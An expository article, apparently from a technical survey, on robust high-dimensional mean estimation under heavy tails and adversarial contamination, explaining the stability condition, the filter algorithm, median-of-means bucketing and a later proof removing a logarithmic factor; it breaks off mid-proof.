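# Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia on robust mean estimation for heavy-tailed data via stability

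## Estimating a mean from heavy-tailed and corrupted data

Mean estimation is the task of estimating the expected value μ of an unknown probability distribution from n independent samples. The usual estimator is the sample mean, which is the sum of the points divided by n. No estimator does better when the distribution is Gaussian. Real data depart from the Gaussian case in two important ways. The distribution may be heavy-tailed, which here means that the statistician assumes only a few finite moments, often just a covariance, so a genuine observation can occasionally be enormous. Some points may also not come from the distribution at all, because an instrument failed, a clerk mistyped, or someone planted false records to bias the estimate.

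For some years researchers built separate algorithms for heavy-tailed data and corrupted data. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, showed that a single condition on a finite set of points, called stability, is enough to handle both. Ilias Diakonikolas and Ankit Pensia were then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Daniel Kane at the University of California, San Diego; the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In most of the paper, they prove that existing algorithms are far more accurate than earlier analyses had shown. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020) independently found a closely related link in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*. According to *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026), Cherapanamjeri and Lee later proved that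 an estimator optimal against adversarial contamination is also optimal for heavy tails.

### What the adversary may do

Diakonikolas and colleagues work in the strong contamination model, which starts with n points drawn from the distribution. An adversary inspects all the points and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. The estimator receives only the resulting dataset. The contamination fraction ε is always below 1/2. The original points that remain are called inliers, and the replacements outliers.

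Weaker adversaries appear throughout the literature. In the model that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each point comes from a mixture (1 − ε)D + εN of the true distribution D and a noise distribution N, so the adversary must choose N without seeing the sample and cannot remove points. Under additive contamination, the adversary can only add points. Removal matters because an adversary can delete the largest values in some direction and shift the average of the rest without leaving any point that looks unusual. Recent work, such as *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026), still usually assumes strong contamination.

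Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that any algorithm that withstands an adversary who cannot see the sample will also withstand one who can, provided the statistician collects a polynomially larger data set and runs the algorithm on a random part of it. Under their general bound, the size of the larger data set grows as the fourth power of the number of points the algorithm uses. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a statistician with 10,000 points would therefore keep about 10. That loss is too large for studying how fast the error shrinks with n, so the strong model, in which the adversary sees the sample, still needs its own analysis here.

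### The accuracy to aim for

Write d for the number of coordinates, and measure the error of an estimate μ̂ by the Euclidean distance ‖μ̂ − μ‖. The failure probability τ is the probability that the error exceeds the stated bound. On Gaussian data with identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction and no correlations), the sample mean has error at most a constant times

√(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n)

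with probability at least 1 − τ. This is the subgaussian rate. The plus sign is the important part of it: a demand for more confidence costs the same small amount in a thousand dimensions as in one.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) shows that no estimator can avoid the confidence term, even in one dimension. The argument uses two distributions that equal 0 except with a small probability p, when one equals c and the other −c. If p is about log(2/τ)/(2n), a sample consists entirely of zeros with probability at least 2τ. Such a sample gives no information about which distribution produced it, so any estimator must be wrong by at least pc for one of the two. Fixing the variance at 1 makes pc about √p, which is of order √(log(1/τ)/n).

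The sample mean reaches this rate on Gaussian data and misses it badly once only the covariance is known to be finite. Its average squared error is still d/n, but to turn an average into a guarantee one has to use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives √(d/(nτ)). Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, sets this beside a simple repair: split the sample into buckets, average each one, and take a median of the averages. With the geometric median, the point whose total distance to the averages is least, the guarantee improves to √(d·log(1/τ)/n). For identity covariance, d = 100 and n = 10,000, with constants ignored, the formulas give these errors:

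| Guarantee | Formula | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, by Chebyshev | √(d/(nτ)) | 3.16 | 100 |
| Geometric median of bucket averages | √(d·log(1/τ)/n) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Subgaussian rate | √(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Chebyshev's inequality is nearly exact for some distributions. Suppose a point is at the origin except with probability one in ten million, when it lands about 31,600 away in a random direction. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity. About one in every thousand samples of 10,000 points will contain such a distant point, which moves the sample mean by 31,600/10,000, or 3.16, even though nobody has tampered with the data.

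However, the bound for the geometric median in *Estimation of the covariance structure of heavy-tailed distributions* (2017) has a constant factor of 11. This makes the guarantee about 3.1 at τ = 0.001, hardly better than Chebyshev's. At τ = 0.000001 it is about 4.2, compared with 100 for Chebyshev's. The proven advantage of these methods is therefore in the high-confidence regime, and comparing rates is of little use for modest values of τ.

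Outliers add a third term. A single planted point can drag the sample mean anywhere, so the sample mean has no guarantee at all. The best possible error, when the inliers have covariance at most the identity, is of order

√(d/n) + √(log(1/τ)/n) + √ε.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* why the last term is unavoidable. Suppose a distribution has a fraction ε of its mass at distance 1/√ε from the rest. Its variance is about 1, and that small fraction moves its mean by √ε. An adversary can delete those points and replace them with ordinary ones. The data then look like a sample from a distribution that never had them, so more data will not help. In the running example, 1% contamination adds 0.1, for a total of 0.23. Before 2016, every efficient method had an error of order √(εd), which is 1 here and grows with the dimension.

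For a general covariance Σ, the dimension term becomes √(tr(Σ)/n), where tr(Σ) is the sum of the coordinate variances. The other two terms are multiplied by √‖Σ‖, where the spectral norm ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Lugosi and Mendelson had already achieved this accuracy with a multivariate trimmed mean, but computing it takes time exponential in d. They left open whether an efficient algorithm could match it.

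### Stability

Diakonikolas and colleagues approach the problem through a property of finite sets of points. Fix ε below 1/2 and δ at least ε. A finite set S is (ε, δ)-stable with respect to μ and σ² if every subset S′ that keeps at least a 1 − ε share of S satisfies

- (i) ‖μ_S′ − μ‖ ≤ σδ, and
- (ii) ‖M_S′ − σ²I‖ ≤ σ²δ²/ε.

Here μ_S′ is the average of the points in S′, I is the identity matrix, and M_S′ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over S′, which is the second-moment matrix around the true mean μ. Since σ only sets the scale, it can be taken to be 1 without loss of generality.

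Condition (i) limits how far a small deletion can move the mean. The mean moves most when the deleted ε share consists of the points farthest out in one direction. Cutting the top 1% off Gaussian values with variance 1 lowers the average of the rest by about 0.03. For the least favourable distribution with variance 1, the drop is about 0.1, or √ε, so δ of order √ε is the natural size when only the covariance is known. Condition (ii) keeps the second moment in every direction within a factor 1 ± δ²/ε of σ², again after any small deletion. The quantity δ²/ε is the variance that outliers add when they shift the mean by δ, as the next calculation will show. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) has a version of the conditions that replaces the shared δ with separate parameters for the mean and the covariance.

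A NeurIPS reviewer of *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* raised a good objection to condition (ii), which is that it makes a comparison with the identity even though the true covariance may look nothing like it. If the data lie on a line in a hundred-dimensional space, the variance is zero in ninety-nine directions, and such a set seems bound to fail the condition.

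Condition (ii) can hold even when the covariance is far from a multiple of the identity, so long as δ² is at least ε. The condition requires every second moment to lie between σ²(1 − δ²/ε) and σ²(1 + δ²/ε). When δ² ≥ ε, the lower bound is zero or negative, and since second moments are never negative, the condition only caps the variance. If the covariance is only assumed to be bounded, δ is never smaller than order √ε, so this cap is enough. The reviewer's worry is justified for smaller δ, where the lower bound is a real constraint and the covariance has to be close to a known multiple of the identity.

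### Why small variance certifies the mean

In high dimensions, distance from the centre does not identify the harmful outliers. With d = 10,000, a typical point from a standard Gaussian lies about 100 from the mean. An adversary can place 1% of the data at that same distance, all in the same direction, and move the average by about 1 without any planted point being unusually far from the mean.

What gives them away is the variance along their common direction. Suppose outliers with total mass ε shift the average by s in some direction. They must then lie s/ε from the mean on average in that direction, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so they contribute at least

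ε · (s/ε)² = s²/ε

to the variance there. For ε = 0.01 and s = 1 this is 100, in a direction where the inliers have variance 1. Outliers scattered in all directions would add no such spike, but their effects on the mean largely cancel, and an estimator can afford to leave them in. A shift of 0.1 adds only 1 to the variance, about as much as honest data may have anyway. This is the √ε limit again, seen from the side of the algorithm.

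The calculation can be reversed to certify the mean. If no direction of the corrupted data has variance above V, the outliers cannot have moved the mean by much more than √(εV). The survey by Diakonikolas and Kane proves a precise version for σ = 1. If the clean set is (ε, δ)-stable and the largest variance of the corrupted set is at most 1 + λ, then the average of the corrupted set is within O(δ + √(ελ)) of μ. To prove this, they split the corrupted covariance into the spread of the inliers, the spread of the outliers, and a term ε(1 − ε)g², where g is the distance between the two group averages. The total is at most 1 + λ, and condition (ii) gives a lower bound on the inliers' contribution, so the remainder limits g. The outliers shift the mean by εg.

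So λ of order δ²/ε is small enough to make the error O(δ). This condition can be checked because computing the top eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is routine and does not require knowing which points are outliers.

### The filter

An algorithm must reduce the variance in any direction where it is too large. The filter does this by repeatedly finding such a direction and lowering the weight of the points far out along it. In 2016, Diakonikolas and Kane with four co-authors, and separately Lai, Rao and Vempala, published the first efficient high-dimensional estimators whose error did not grow as a power of the dimension. A 2017 paper by the first group adapted the filter to distributions with only a bounded covariance, and the 2019 survey put the stability condition into the form given above.

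Diakonikolas and colleagues describe, in an appendix, a version that needs to know ε but not the scale σ. It starts by giving every point of the corrupted set T the same weight, 1/|T|, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean and the weighted covariance of the points.
2. Find (approximately) the top eigenvector v of that covariance, the direction in which the data vary most.
3. Give each point x the score g(x), the squared distance between x and the weighted mean along v.
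4. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring points, just enough of them to carry a total weight of ε, and set all other scores to zero. Call the result f(x).
5. Let m be the largest f(x) among points that still have weight, and multiply the weight of each point by 1 − f(x)/m.
6. Stop once the total weight has fallen below 1 − 2ε, and return the weighted mean.

The top scorer loses all its weight in every round, so the loop ends after at most |T| rounds.

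In the earlier example, 1% of the points are outliers, all displaced by 100 in one direction, and the inliers have mean 0 and variance 1 in that direction. The weighted mean starts at 1, so each outlier scores 99², or 9,801, while the inliers score about 2 on average. Unless some inlier lies equally far out, the outliers make up the top 1% of the weight, and the first round removes them all. If an adversary instead spreads the outliers so that they overlap with the tail of the inliers, every round also removes some inliers.

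The filter works because the outliers lose more weight in each round than the inliers do, as long as the variance is still too large. Stability guarantees this invariant. When σ = 1 and the top variance is 1 + λ, the inliers can account for about 1 of it, by the upper bound in condition (ii), so most of the excess λ must come from the outliers' scores. The outliers make up at most an ε share of the data, and step 4 selects the highest-scoring ε share, so the selected scores sum to at least the total of the outliers' scores. Stability keeps the inliers' second moment within δ²/ε of 1, both with and without their selected points, so the selected inliers contribute at most about 2δ²/ε. In the survey, Diakonikolas and Kane show that once λ exceeds 8δ²/ε, and δ and ε/δ are small enough, inliers account for at most half of the selected total. Since each point loses weight in proportion to its score,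 the invariant follows.

The stopping rule also relies on the invariant. If σ were known, the filter could stop as soon as the top variance fell to σ²(1 + O(δ²/ε)), where the certificate applies. Without σ, that point can't be detected, so the filter is designed to run past it. The outliers start with total weight ε, and up to that point the inliers lose less weight than the outliers, so the filter has removed less than 2ε in total when it gets there. Running until 2ε has been removed therefore guarantees passing it. The extra rounds remove only another O(ε) of weight and raise the covariance by at most a factor of 1 + O(ε), which the certificate tolerates. In the example above, the filter removes a little more than 1% of the inliers after every outlier is gone, and condition (i) keeps the resulting error small.

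Kamath notes that assuming ε is known usually doesn't matter much, though there are exceptions when both ε and the covariance are unknown.

### Any stability-based algorithm will do

The filter is one of several algorithms that satisfy the same general theorem. Let S be the clean sample and T the version the adversary hands over. Suppose S contains a subset S′ with at least a 1 − ε share of its points, and S′ is (Cε, δ)-stable with respect to μ and σ² for a large enough constant C. Then a polynomial-time algorithm, given T and ε, returns an estimate with

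‖μ̂ − μ‖ = O(σδ).

The factor C allows for the inliers that the algorithm discards. More importantly, only a subset S′ of the sample needs to be stable, because the analysis can count the points outside S′ as additional outliers. The estimator works the same way whether an adversary planted an extreme point or a heavy-tailed distribution produced it.

Diakonikolas and colleagues call an algorithm stability-based if its guarantee has this form. They list the filter, methods that search for good weights by convex programming, and methods that use gradient descent. The convex approach also runs in polynomial time, but it is slow when it relies on the ellipsoid method. Some early filters don't meet the definition because they also required the inliers to obey Gaussian-like tail bounds, which heavy-tailed data would violate.

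One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper never specified the polynomial bounding its running time, so the method might still be impractical. Hopkins and colleagues show that a close relative of the filter runs in time of order nd², up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is about a hundred million basic operations before constants and logarithms, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. They treat the reweighting as an instance of multiplicative weights, a standard procedure in online learning, and derive the bound from a textbook inequality.

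The theorem gives an estimate for any set of points with a stable core, and the error depends only on δ. The distribution matters only in showing that, with probability at least 1 − τ, n draws from a heavy-tailed distribution contain such a core with δ small enough to achieve the target rate.

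## The first result: filtering the raw sample when only the covariance is bounded

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that such a core exists whenever the distribution has a finite covariance Σ. Let S be a sample of n independent draws, and set

ε′ = Θ(ε + log(1/τ)/n),

where Θ hides constant factors. If ε′ is below a small constant, then with probability at least 1 − τ the sample contains a subset S′ of at least (1 − ε′)n points that is (2ε′, δ)-stable with respect to μ and ‖Σ‖, with

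δ = O(√(r(Σ)·log r(Σ)/n) + √ε + √(log(1/τ)/n)).

Here r(Σ) = tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ is the stable rank, a measure of effective dimension. It equals d when the variance is the same in every direction, and is smaller otherwise. If one of a hundred uncorrelated coordinates has variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.01, the stable rank is 1.99.

The 2 in 2ε′ can be any constant, so S′ meets the requirement of the general theorem on stability-based algorithms. Multiplying δ by √‖Σ‖ then gives the error. Any stability-based algorithm that receives the corrupted sample and ε′ returns, with probability at least 1 − τ, an estimate with

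‖μ̂ − μ‖ = O(√(tr(Σ)·log r(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ε) + √(‖Σ‖·log(1/τ)/n)).

The contamination and confidence terms are the best possible, but the dimension term is too large by a factor of √log r(Σ). In the running example (identity covariance, d = 100, n = 10,000, 1% contamination, τ = 0.001), this factor raises the dimension term from 0.10 to 0.21 and the total from 0.23 to 0.34, ignoring constants. A statistician would need 4.6 times as many points, about 46,000, to bring the dimension term back to 0.10. Beyond that sample size, the contamination term is larger than the dimension term, and the factor no longer affects the order of the error.

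The filter is an existing algorithm, and its 2017 analysis gave an error of order √ε + √(d·log d/n), but only for a constant failure probability. The standard way to raise the confidence of such a method is to run it on about log(1/τ) separate parts of the data and take a median of the answers. Each part has fewer points, so log(1/τ) multiplies the dimension term, as it does for the geometric median. Two efficient algorithms from 2019 and 2020 achieved the subgaussian rate with outliers present, but their analyses covered only additive contamination.

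### Counting the worst inliers as outliers

The theorem is about a subset because the full sample is usually not stable, even before an adversary corrupts it. In the earlier example with very rare points about 31,600 from the origin, one such point in a sample of 10,000 shifts the mean enough to violate condition (i). It also adds 31,600²/10,000, or about 100,000, to the second moment in its own direction, where condition (ii) allows a value of order 1. Deleting that point restores both conditions. More generally, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, at the confidence they want, the standard matrix Chernoff bound limits the second-moment matrix of the full sample only to order d, ignoring logarithms.

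The size of ε′ depends on how many such points a sample may contain. If a single draw is extreme with probability well below ε′, more than ε′n draws are extreme with probability at most about e^(−ε′n). To keep this below τ, we must allow for roughly log(1/τ) extreme points, in addition to the εn that the adversary controls. In the running example, that means about 7 points on top of 100, before constants.

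The statistician therefore runs the filter with ε′ in place of ε, so that it can discard the worst inliers as well as the planted points. Even with clean data, the filter has to discard a few points, and the number depends on the confidence the statistician wants.

The requirement that log(1/τ)/n stay below a constant is not a weakness of the proof. The earlier lower bound shows why. Its two distributions differ only in a rare value, c or −c, of probability p, so a sample from either consists entirely of zeros with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Write L for log(1/τ)/n. Choosing p so that this probability is just above τ, and c so that the variance is 1, forces an error of about

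√(e^L − 1)

on any estimator. For small L this is close to √L, which matches the subgaussian rate. At L = 10 it is 148, while √L is 3.2, so no estimator can keep to the rate there. With 10,000 points the restriction is harmless, since L = 1 would mean a failure probability of e^(−10,000). It can matter for small samples: with 50 points and τ = 0.000001, L is already 0.28.

### Finding a stable subset on paper

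The proof only has to show that S′ exists, because the algorithm doesn't have to find it. We can assume μ = 0 and ‖Σ‖ = 1 by shifting and scaling the data.

Stability is a condition on every large subset of S′, but checking S′ itself is enough. Suppose the mean of S′ is within δ of 0 and its second-moment matrix is within δ²/ε′ of the identity. Deleting an ε′ fraction of the points can raise the second moment in any direction by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε′). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the deletion can move the mean by at most about √ε′ times the square root of the second moment. Together these changes add only O(√ε′) to δ.

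There are about 10²⁴² ways to delete 100 points from 10,000, and no obvious way to pick a good one. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore replace subsets with weightings w of the sample that sum to 1 and give no point more than 1/((1 − ε′)n). Keeping a (1 − ε′) share of the points and weighting them equally gives one such weighting, and every other allowed weighting is a mixture of weightings of this kind. The allowed weightings form a convex set, and the task is now to find one that makes ‖M_w‖ small, where M_w is the second-moment matrix under the weights w.

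Convexity lets them swap a minimum and a maximum. Let A range over the test matrices, meaning the positive semidefinite matrices with trace 1. Each A is a weighted mixture of directions, and xᵀAx is the corresponding average of the squared projections of x. The spectral norm of M_w is the largest value of Σ wᵢxᵢᵀAxᵢ over all A, so by the minimax theorem

min_w ‖M_w‖ = min_w max_A Σ wᵢxᵢᵀAxᵢ = max_A min_w Σ wᵢxᵢᵀAxᵢ.

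In the middle expression, a single w has to work for every test matrix A. In the last one, w may depend on A, so each A gives a separate trimming problem, which is solved by dropping the ε′ share of the points with the largest xᵀAx.

The swap needs mixtures of directions because trimming for one direction at a time can underestimate the sum of squares that remains in the worst direction. Suppose three extreme points lie in a plane, each at distance ℓ from the origin and 120 degrees apart, and the budget allows removing one point's worth of weight. For any single direction, removing the right point leaves a sum of squares of at most 0.75ℓ². But any fixed removal, however it is spread over the three points, leaves at least ℓ² in some direction. The test matrix that averages over all directions in the plane gives the correct value, ℓ².

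A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper identified this use of duality as the new idea. Earlier algorithms used the same dual problem in a descent procedure. Diakonikolas and colleagues use it only in the analysis, where they bound its value to show that a stable set exists.

### Truncation and concentration

The trimming now has to succeed for all test matrices at once. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a threshold Q of order

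1/√ε′ + (1/ε′)·√(tr(Σ)/n)

and show that, except with probability e^(−cε′n) for a constant c, no test matrix has more than ε′n points with xᵀAx above Q². The first part of Q is what Chebyshev's inequality gives for one fixed direction, and the second is the price of covering all of them. In the running example each part is about 10, so Q is about 20.

Lugosi and Mendelson had already proved the corresponding fact for single directions. The extension to a test matrix A uses a random Gaussian vector with covariance A. Any point with xᵀAx above Q² has a projection onto that vector larger than 5Q/8 with probability greater than 1/2. If too many points exceeded the threshold for A, some draw of the vector would give a single direction with too many large projections, contradicting Lugosi and Mendelson's result.

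For each A, the weights can therefore ignore the points above the threshold. This bounds the trimmed average by an average of capped values, min(xᵀAx, Q²), whose expectation is at most 1. The remaining question is how far the capped average can exceed its expectation for the worst A. Talagrand's inequality answers it: with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the supremum of a family of centred sums is at most a constant times

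(its expected value) + v√t + bt,

where b bounds each term and v² bounds the variance of each sum. Here b = Q² and v² is at most nQ². With t = ε′n, the last two terms, divided by n, are Q√ε′ and ε′Q², or about 2 and 4 in the example. Condition (ii) has room for both, because δ²/ε′ is at least of this order. Confidence enters through t, in terms that are added to the expected value and do not multiply it. This is where the plus sign in the final rate comes from.

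Weights that control the second moments may still leave the mean off by about δ/√ε′, which is ten times the allowed error when ε′ = 0.01. Diakonikolas and colleagues fix this by removing up to a further 4ε′ of the weight. They repeat the argument with projections in place of squares, swapping minimum and maximum, capping the projections at ±Q, and applying Talagrand's inequality. Capping adds an error of O(ε′Q), which is within the allowed error. Removing the extra weight raises second moments by at most a factor of 1/(1 − 4ε′), so they remain controlled.

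The last step converts the weights back into a subset. Suppose the weights remove a share α of the total, so that no weight exceeds 1/((1 − α)n). The subset consists of the (1 − 2α)n points with the largest weights. Each of these points has at least half the maximum allowed weight, since otherwise the weights could not sum to 1. Giving them equal weight therefore raises the second moments by at most a constant factor, and the mean stays within O(δ + √α) of μ.

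### The extra logarithm

The factor log r(Σ) enters through the expected value in Talagrand's inequality, and only in the argument for second moments. To bound that expectation, Diakonikolas and colleagues attach an independent random sign ξᵢ = ±1 to each term, which costs a factor of 2. They then remove the cap. A standard result, the contraction principle, permits this because the capped value never changes faster than xᵀAx itself. What remains is the expected norm of a random matrix,

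E‖Σ ξᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ‖,

and the matrix Bernstein inequality bounds it by a constant times

√(n·tr(Σ)·log r(Σ)/ε′) + tr(Σ)·log r(Σ)/ε′.

This inequality also requires a bound on the length of each vector, so the proof first sets aside as outliers all points whose distance from μ exceeds a constant times √(tr(Σ)/ε′). The argument for the mean has no logarithm because it involves the expected length of a sum of vectors, which is at most √(n·tr(Σ)).

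The proof loses the factor when it drops the cap, and a sharper inequality for the uncapped matrix would not recover it. Suppose each draw is ±√d times a randomly chosen coordinate vector, so that the covariance is the identity. With n = d draws, each coordinate comes up once on average, but the most frequent one comes up about log d/log log d times. The sample second moment in that direction equals this count, so the norm of the uncapped matrix grows with the dimension.

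Diakonikolas and colleagues ended their paper with the open question of whether the logarithm is necessary for the raw sample when ε is small. They knew that it is unnecessary when ε is a constant, and that averaging the data in buckets first removes it.

### Removing it

Roberto Oliveira, Zoraida Rico and Philip Thompson prove stability without the logarithm in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, from November 2026. They use the same duality and truncation but keep the cap for longer. If A^½ is the square root of the test matrix A, then xᵀAx = ‖A^½x‖², so the capped quantity is the square of min(‖A^½x‖, Q). The slope of t² is unbounded in general, but it is at most 2Q for t between 0 and Q. Contraction therefore lets them replace the squares with the capped lengths min(‖A^½x‖, Q), with an extra factor of 4Q. They drop the cap only after this step.

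They next write the length ‖A^½x‖ as an average over directions. If g is a standard Gaussian vector, the average of |⟨g, A^½x⟩| is √(2/π) times ‖A^½x‖. Since ⟨g, A^½x⟩ = ⟨A^½g, x⟩, the length ‖A^½x‖ equals a constant, at most √(π/2), times an average of |⟨u, x⟩| over random unit vectors u. The distribution of u depends on A but not on x. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the supremum over test matrices is at most a constant times the supremum over single directions. A further contraction removes the absolute value and leaves the expected length of the average of n vectors, which is at most √(tr(Σ)/n). This argument uses no matrix inequality, so it doesn't require setting aside distant points first.

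The expected deviation is now of order Q√(tr(Σ)/n). Substituting the value of Q gives

(1/ε′)·(√ε′·√(tr(Σ)/n) + tr(Σ)/n) ≤ (1/ε′)·(√ε′ + √(tr(Σ)/n))².

This has the form δ²/ε′ that condition (ii) requires, where δ = √ε′ + √(tr(Σ)/n) has no logarithmic factor. In the running example, the new bound on the expected deviation is about 2, compared with 6.8 from matrix Bernstein, ignoring constants in both.

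Oliveira and colleagues state their theorem for a slightly different notion of stability. They start from a set of good weights w*, which minimise the largest eigenvalue of M_w − Σ among all weightings that remove at most a share α of the sample. Here α is slightly more than ε + log(3/τ)/n and must be below 1/2. The sample is stable with radius R relative to w* if, after removing any further α share of the weight, the mean is within R of μ and the second-moment matrix is within R²/α of Σ. The 2020 definition instead uses a subset, and compares its second moments with ‖Σ‖I. With only a bounded covariance, and α bounded away from 1/2, they prove this with R of order

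√(tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ε) + √(‖Σ‖·log(1/τ)/n).

A short calculation turns this into an answer to the 2020 question. Apply the theorem to an adversary who changes nothing, so that the weights are on the clean sample. The eigenvalues of Σ lie between 0 and ‖Σ‖, so Σ is within ‖Σ‖ of ‖Σ‖I. The second-moment matrix under w* is therefore within

R²/α + ‖Σ‖ ≤ (R + √(‖Σ‖α))²/α

of ‖Σ‖I. The radius has grown by √(‖Σ‖α), which is no larger in order than the contamination and confidence terms already in R. The 2020 rounding argument then converts w* into a subset that is stable in the original sense. The logarithm is thus unnecessary, and the filter attains the full subgaussian rate on the raw sample.

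Oliveira and colleagues report that existing proofs lose logarithmic factors unless the data are preprocessed with median-of-means, although optimal rates without these factors were already known for Gaussian data.

The constants in the new proof are very large. For the running example, with α about 2%, they give a radius of more than 1,000, whereas the formula without constants gives 0.23. The theorem establishes how the error scales with n, the covariance, ε and τ, but its bound is too large to be a useful numerical error bar at this sample size.

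## The second result: averaging in buckets first, and the link to median-of-means

In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues could already remove the logarithm, but only by first splitting the sample at random into buckets, averaging each bucket, and running the filter on the averages. The averaging step comes from median-of-means, which statisticians had developed into a method for heavy-tailed data without outliers.

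### Median-of-means

In one dimension, the method splits the data into k = 8·log(1/τ) equal buckets and returns the median of their averages. If the distribution has variance 1, a bucket average has variance k/n, so by Chebyshev's inequality it differs from μ by more than 2√(k/n) with probability at most 1/4. The median can be off by that much only if at least half of the bucket averages are. Since the buckets are independent, this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8), which is τ. For n = 10,000 and τ = 0.001, the method needs 56 buckets and gives an error of at most 0.15, however heavy the tails are.

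In higher dimensions there are several ways to define a median, and the geometric median misses the subgaussian rate. Lugosi and Mendelson found a definition that attains it in *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2019). They take k to be a large multiple of log(1/τ) and show that, with probability at least 1 − τ, at least 99% of the bucket averages lie within O(r) of μ in every direction at once, where

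r = √(tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖·log(1/τ)/n).

Their estimator is any point μ̂ that has the same property for most of the averages. Any such point is within O(r) of μ. When the averages are projected onto the line through μ and μ̂, nearly all of them are close to μ and most are close to μ̂, so at least one is close to both.

μ̂ is hard to compute because the property covers infinitely many directions, and known algorithms for this estimator take time exponential in d. Samuel Hopkins gave the first polynomial-time version in 2020, using a convex program from the sum-of-squares method that replaces the check of every direction with an algebraic certificate. Depersin (2021) gives the running time of Hopkins's algorithm as order n²⁴ + nd in *Statistical and Computational Complexities of Robust and High-Dimensional Estimation Problems*. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Nicolas Flammarion and Peter Bartlett reduced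 the running time to n⁴ + n²d with a descent method.

Jules Depersin and Guillaume Lecué gave an algorithm that runs in nearly linear time in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019). It starts at the coordinate-wise median of the bucket averages, which can be off by about √d times the target error. In each round it approximately solves a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices, to find a direction that points roughly towards μ. It then moves along that direction to the median of the projected averages. While the estimate is far from μ, each round cuts its squared distance from μ by about a fifth, so the number of rounds grows only with log d and is 42 for d = 100.

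In the journal version of *Robust sub-Gaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, Depersin and Lecué (2022) also show how to choose k without knowing the number of outliers. In *A Fast Spectral Algorithm for Mean Estimation with Sub-Gaussian Rates*, Lei, Luh and colleagues (2019) replace the semidefinite program with eigenvector computations.

Lugosi and Mendelson had asked whether an efficient algorithm could match their trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values in every direction. Their question was still open for data with outliers.

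### Running the filter on bucket averages

Diakonikolas and colleagues set k = ⌊ε′n⌋, where ε′ is of order ε + log(1/τ)/n as before. The number of buckets is therefore a constant times εn + log(1/τ). They prove that any stability-based algorithm, run on the k averages, returns an estimate with

‖μ̂ − μ‖ = O(√(tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ε) + √(‖Σ‖·log(1/τ)/n))

with probability at least 1 − τ. This matches the trimmed mean up to constants, so the answer to Lugosi and Mendelson's question is yes. The √ε term remains even when the data are Gaussian, a loss that the third result avoids.

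The constant in k has to be large enough that only a small share of the buckets contain outliers. Suppose an adversary corrupts 5 of 10,000 points, and the statistician forms 500 buckets of 20. Even if every corrupted point lands in a different bucket, only 5 buckets, or 1%, are affected. The contamination fraction for the filter is then 0.01 instead of 0.0005, but the bucket averages have one-twentieth of the variance of the original points.

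If the adversary corrupts 1% of the points, as in the running example, the same 500 buckets don't help, because about 91 of them (18%) would contain an outlier. To guarantee that at most 1% of the buckets contain an outlier, we would need 10,000 buckets of one point each, which is the raw sample. Bucketing is useful only when ε is far below the contamination that the algorithm can tolerate.

The error bound follows from a stability theorem for the averages. A bucket average has covariance kΣ/n. With probability at least 1 − τ, at least 95% of the averages of the clean data form a set that is (0.1, δ)-stable with respect to μ and σ² = k‖Σ‖/n, where

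δ = O(√(r(Σ)/k) + 1).

Multiplying by σ gives

σδ = O(√(tr(Σ)/n) + √(k‖Σ‖/n)).

The number of buckets cancels from the dimension term, and in the other term k/n is of order ε + log(1/τ)/n. (The formal theorems print r(Σ)/n in place of r(Σ)/k. This must be a slip, because it would put the error below the known lower bound, and the proof gives r(Σ)/k.)

The choice of k can make the error bound much larger at moderate sample sizes. With 500 buckets, identity covariance and d = 100, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.22. For ε = 0.0005 and τ = 0.001, the ideal contamination and confidence terms add up to only 0.05. The second term is larger than this because there are 100 times as many buckets as outliers. Filtering the raw sample instead would add 0.11 for the logarithm, so with all other constants ignored, bucketing gives a larger bound here. Its advantage in the theorem appears as the dimension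 grows.

### From counting to stability

The proof of stability starts from the property that Lugosi and Mendelson discovered, in the form that Depersin and Lecué gave it for test matrices. Let z₁, …, z_k be the bucket averages of the clean data. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ck) for a constant c, every test matrix A satisfies

(zᵢ − μ)ᵀA(zᵢ − μ) ≤ σ²δ²

for at least 99% of the buckets.

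When the data are heavy-tailed, a count is easier to control than a sum, because changing one bucket average, however extreme, alters the number of far-off averages in any direction by at most 1. The largest such count over all directions therefore stays near its expected value, except with probability exponentially small in k. Depersin and Lecué bound that expected value using the expected length of an average of vectors, so no logarithm appears. The Gaussian-vector argument described for the raw sample then extends the count from directions to test matrices.

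Diakonikolas and colleagues need only a few more lines. Consider weights on the buckets that sum to 1, with none above 1/(0.99k). Exchanging minimum and maximum as before gives

min_w ‖M_w‖ = max_A min_w Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − μ)ᵀA(zᵢ − μ) ≤ σ²δ².

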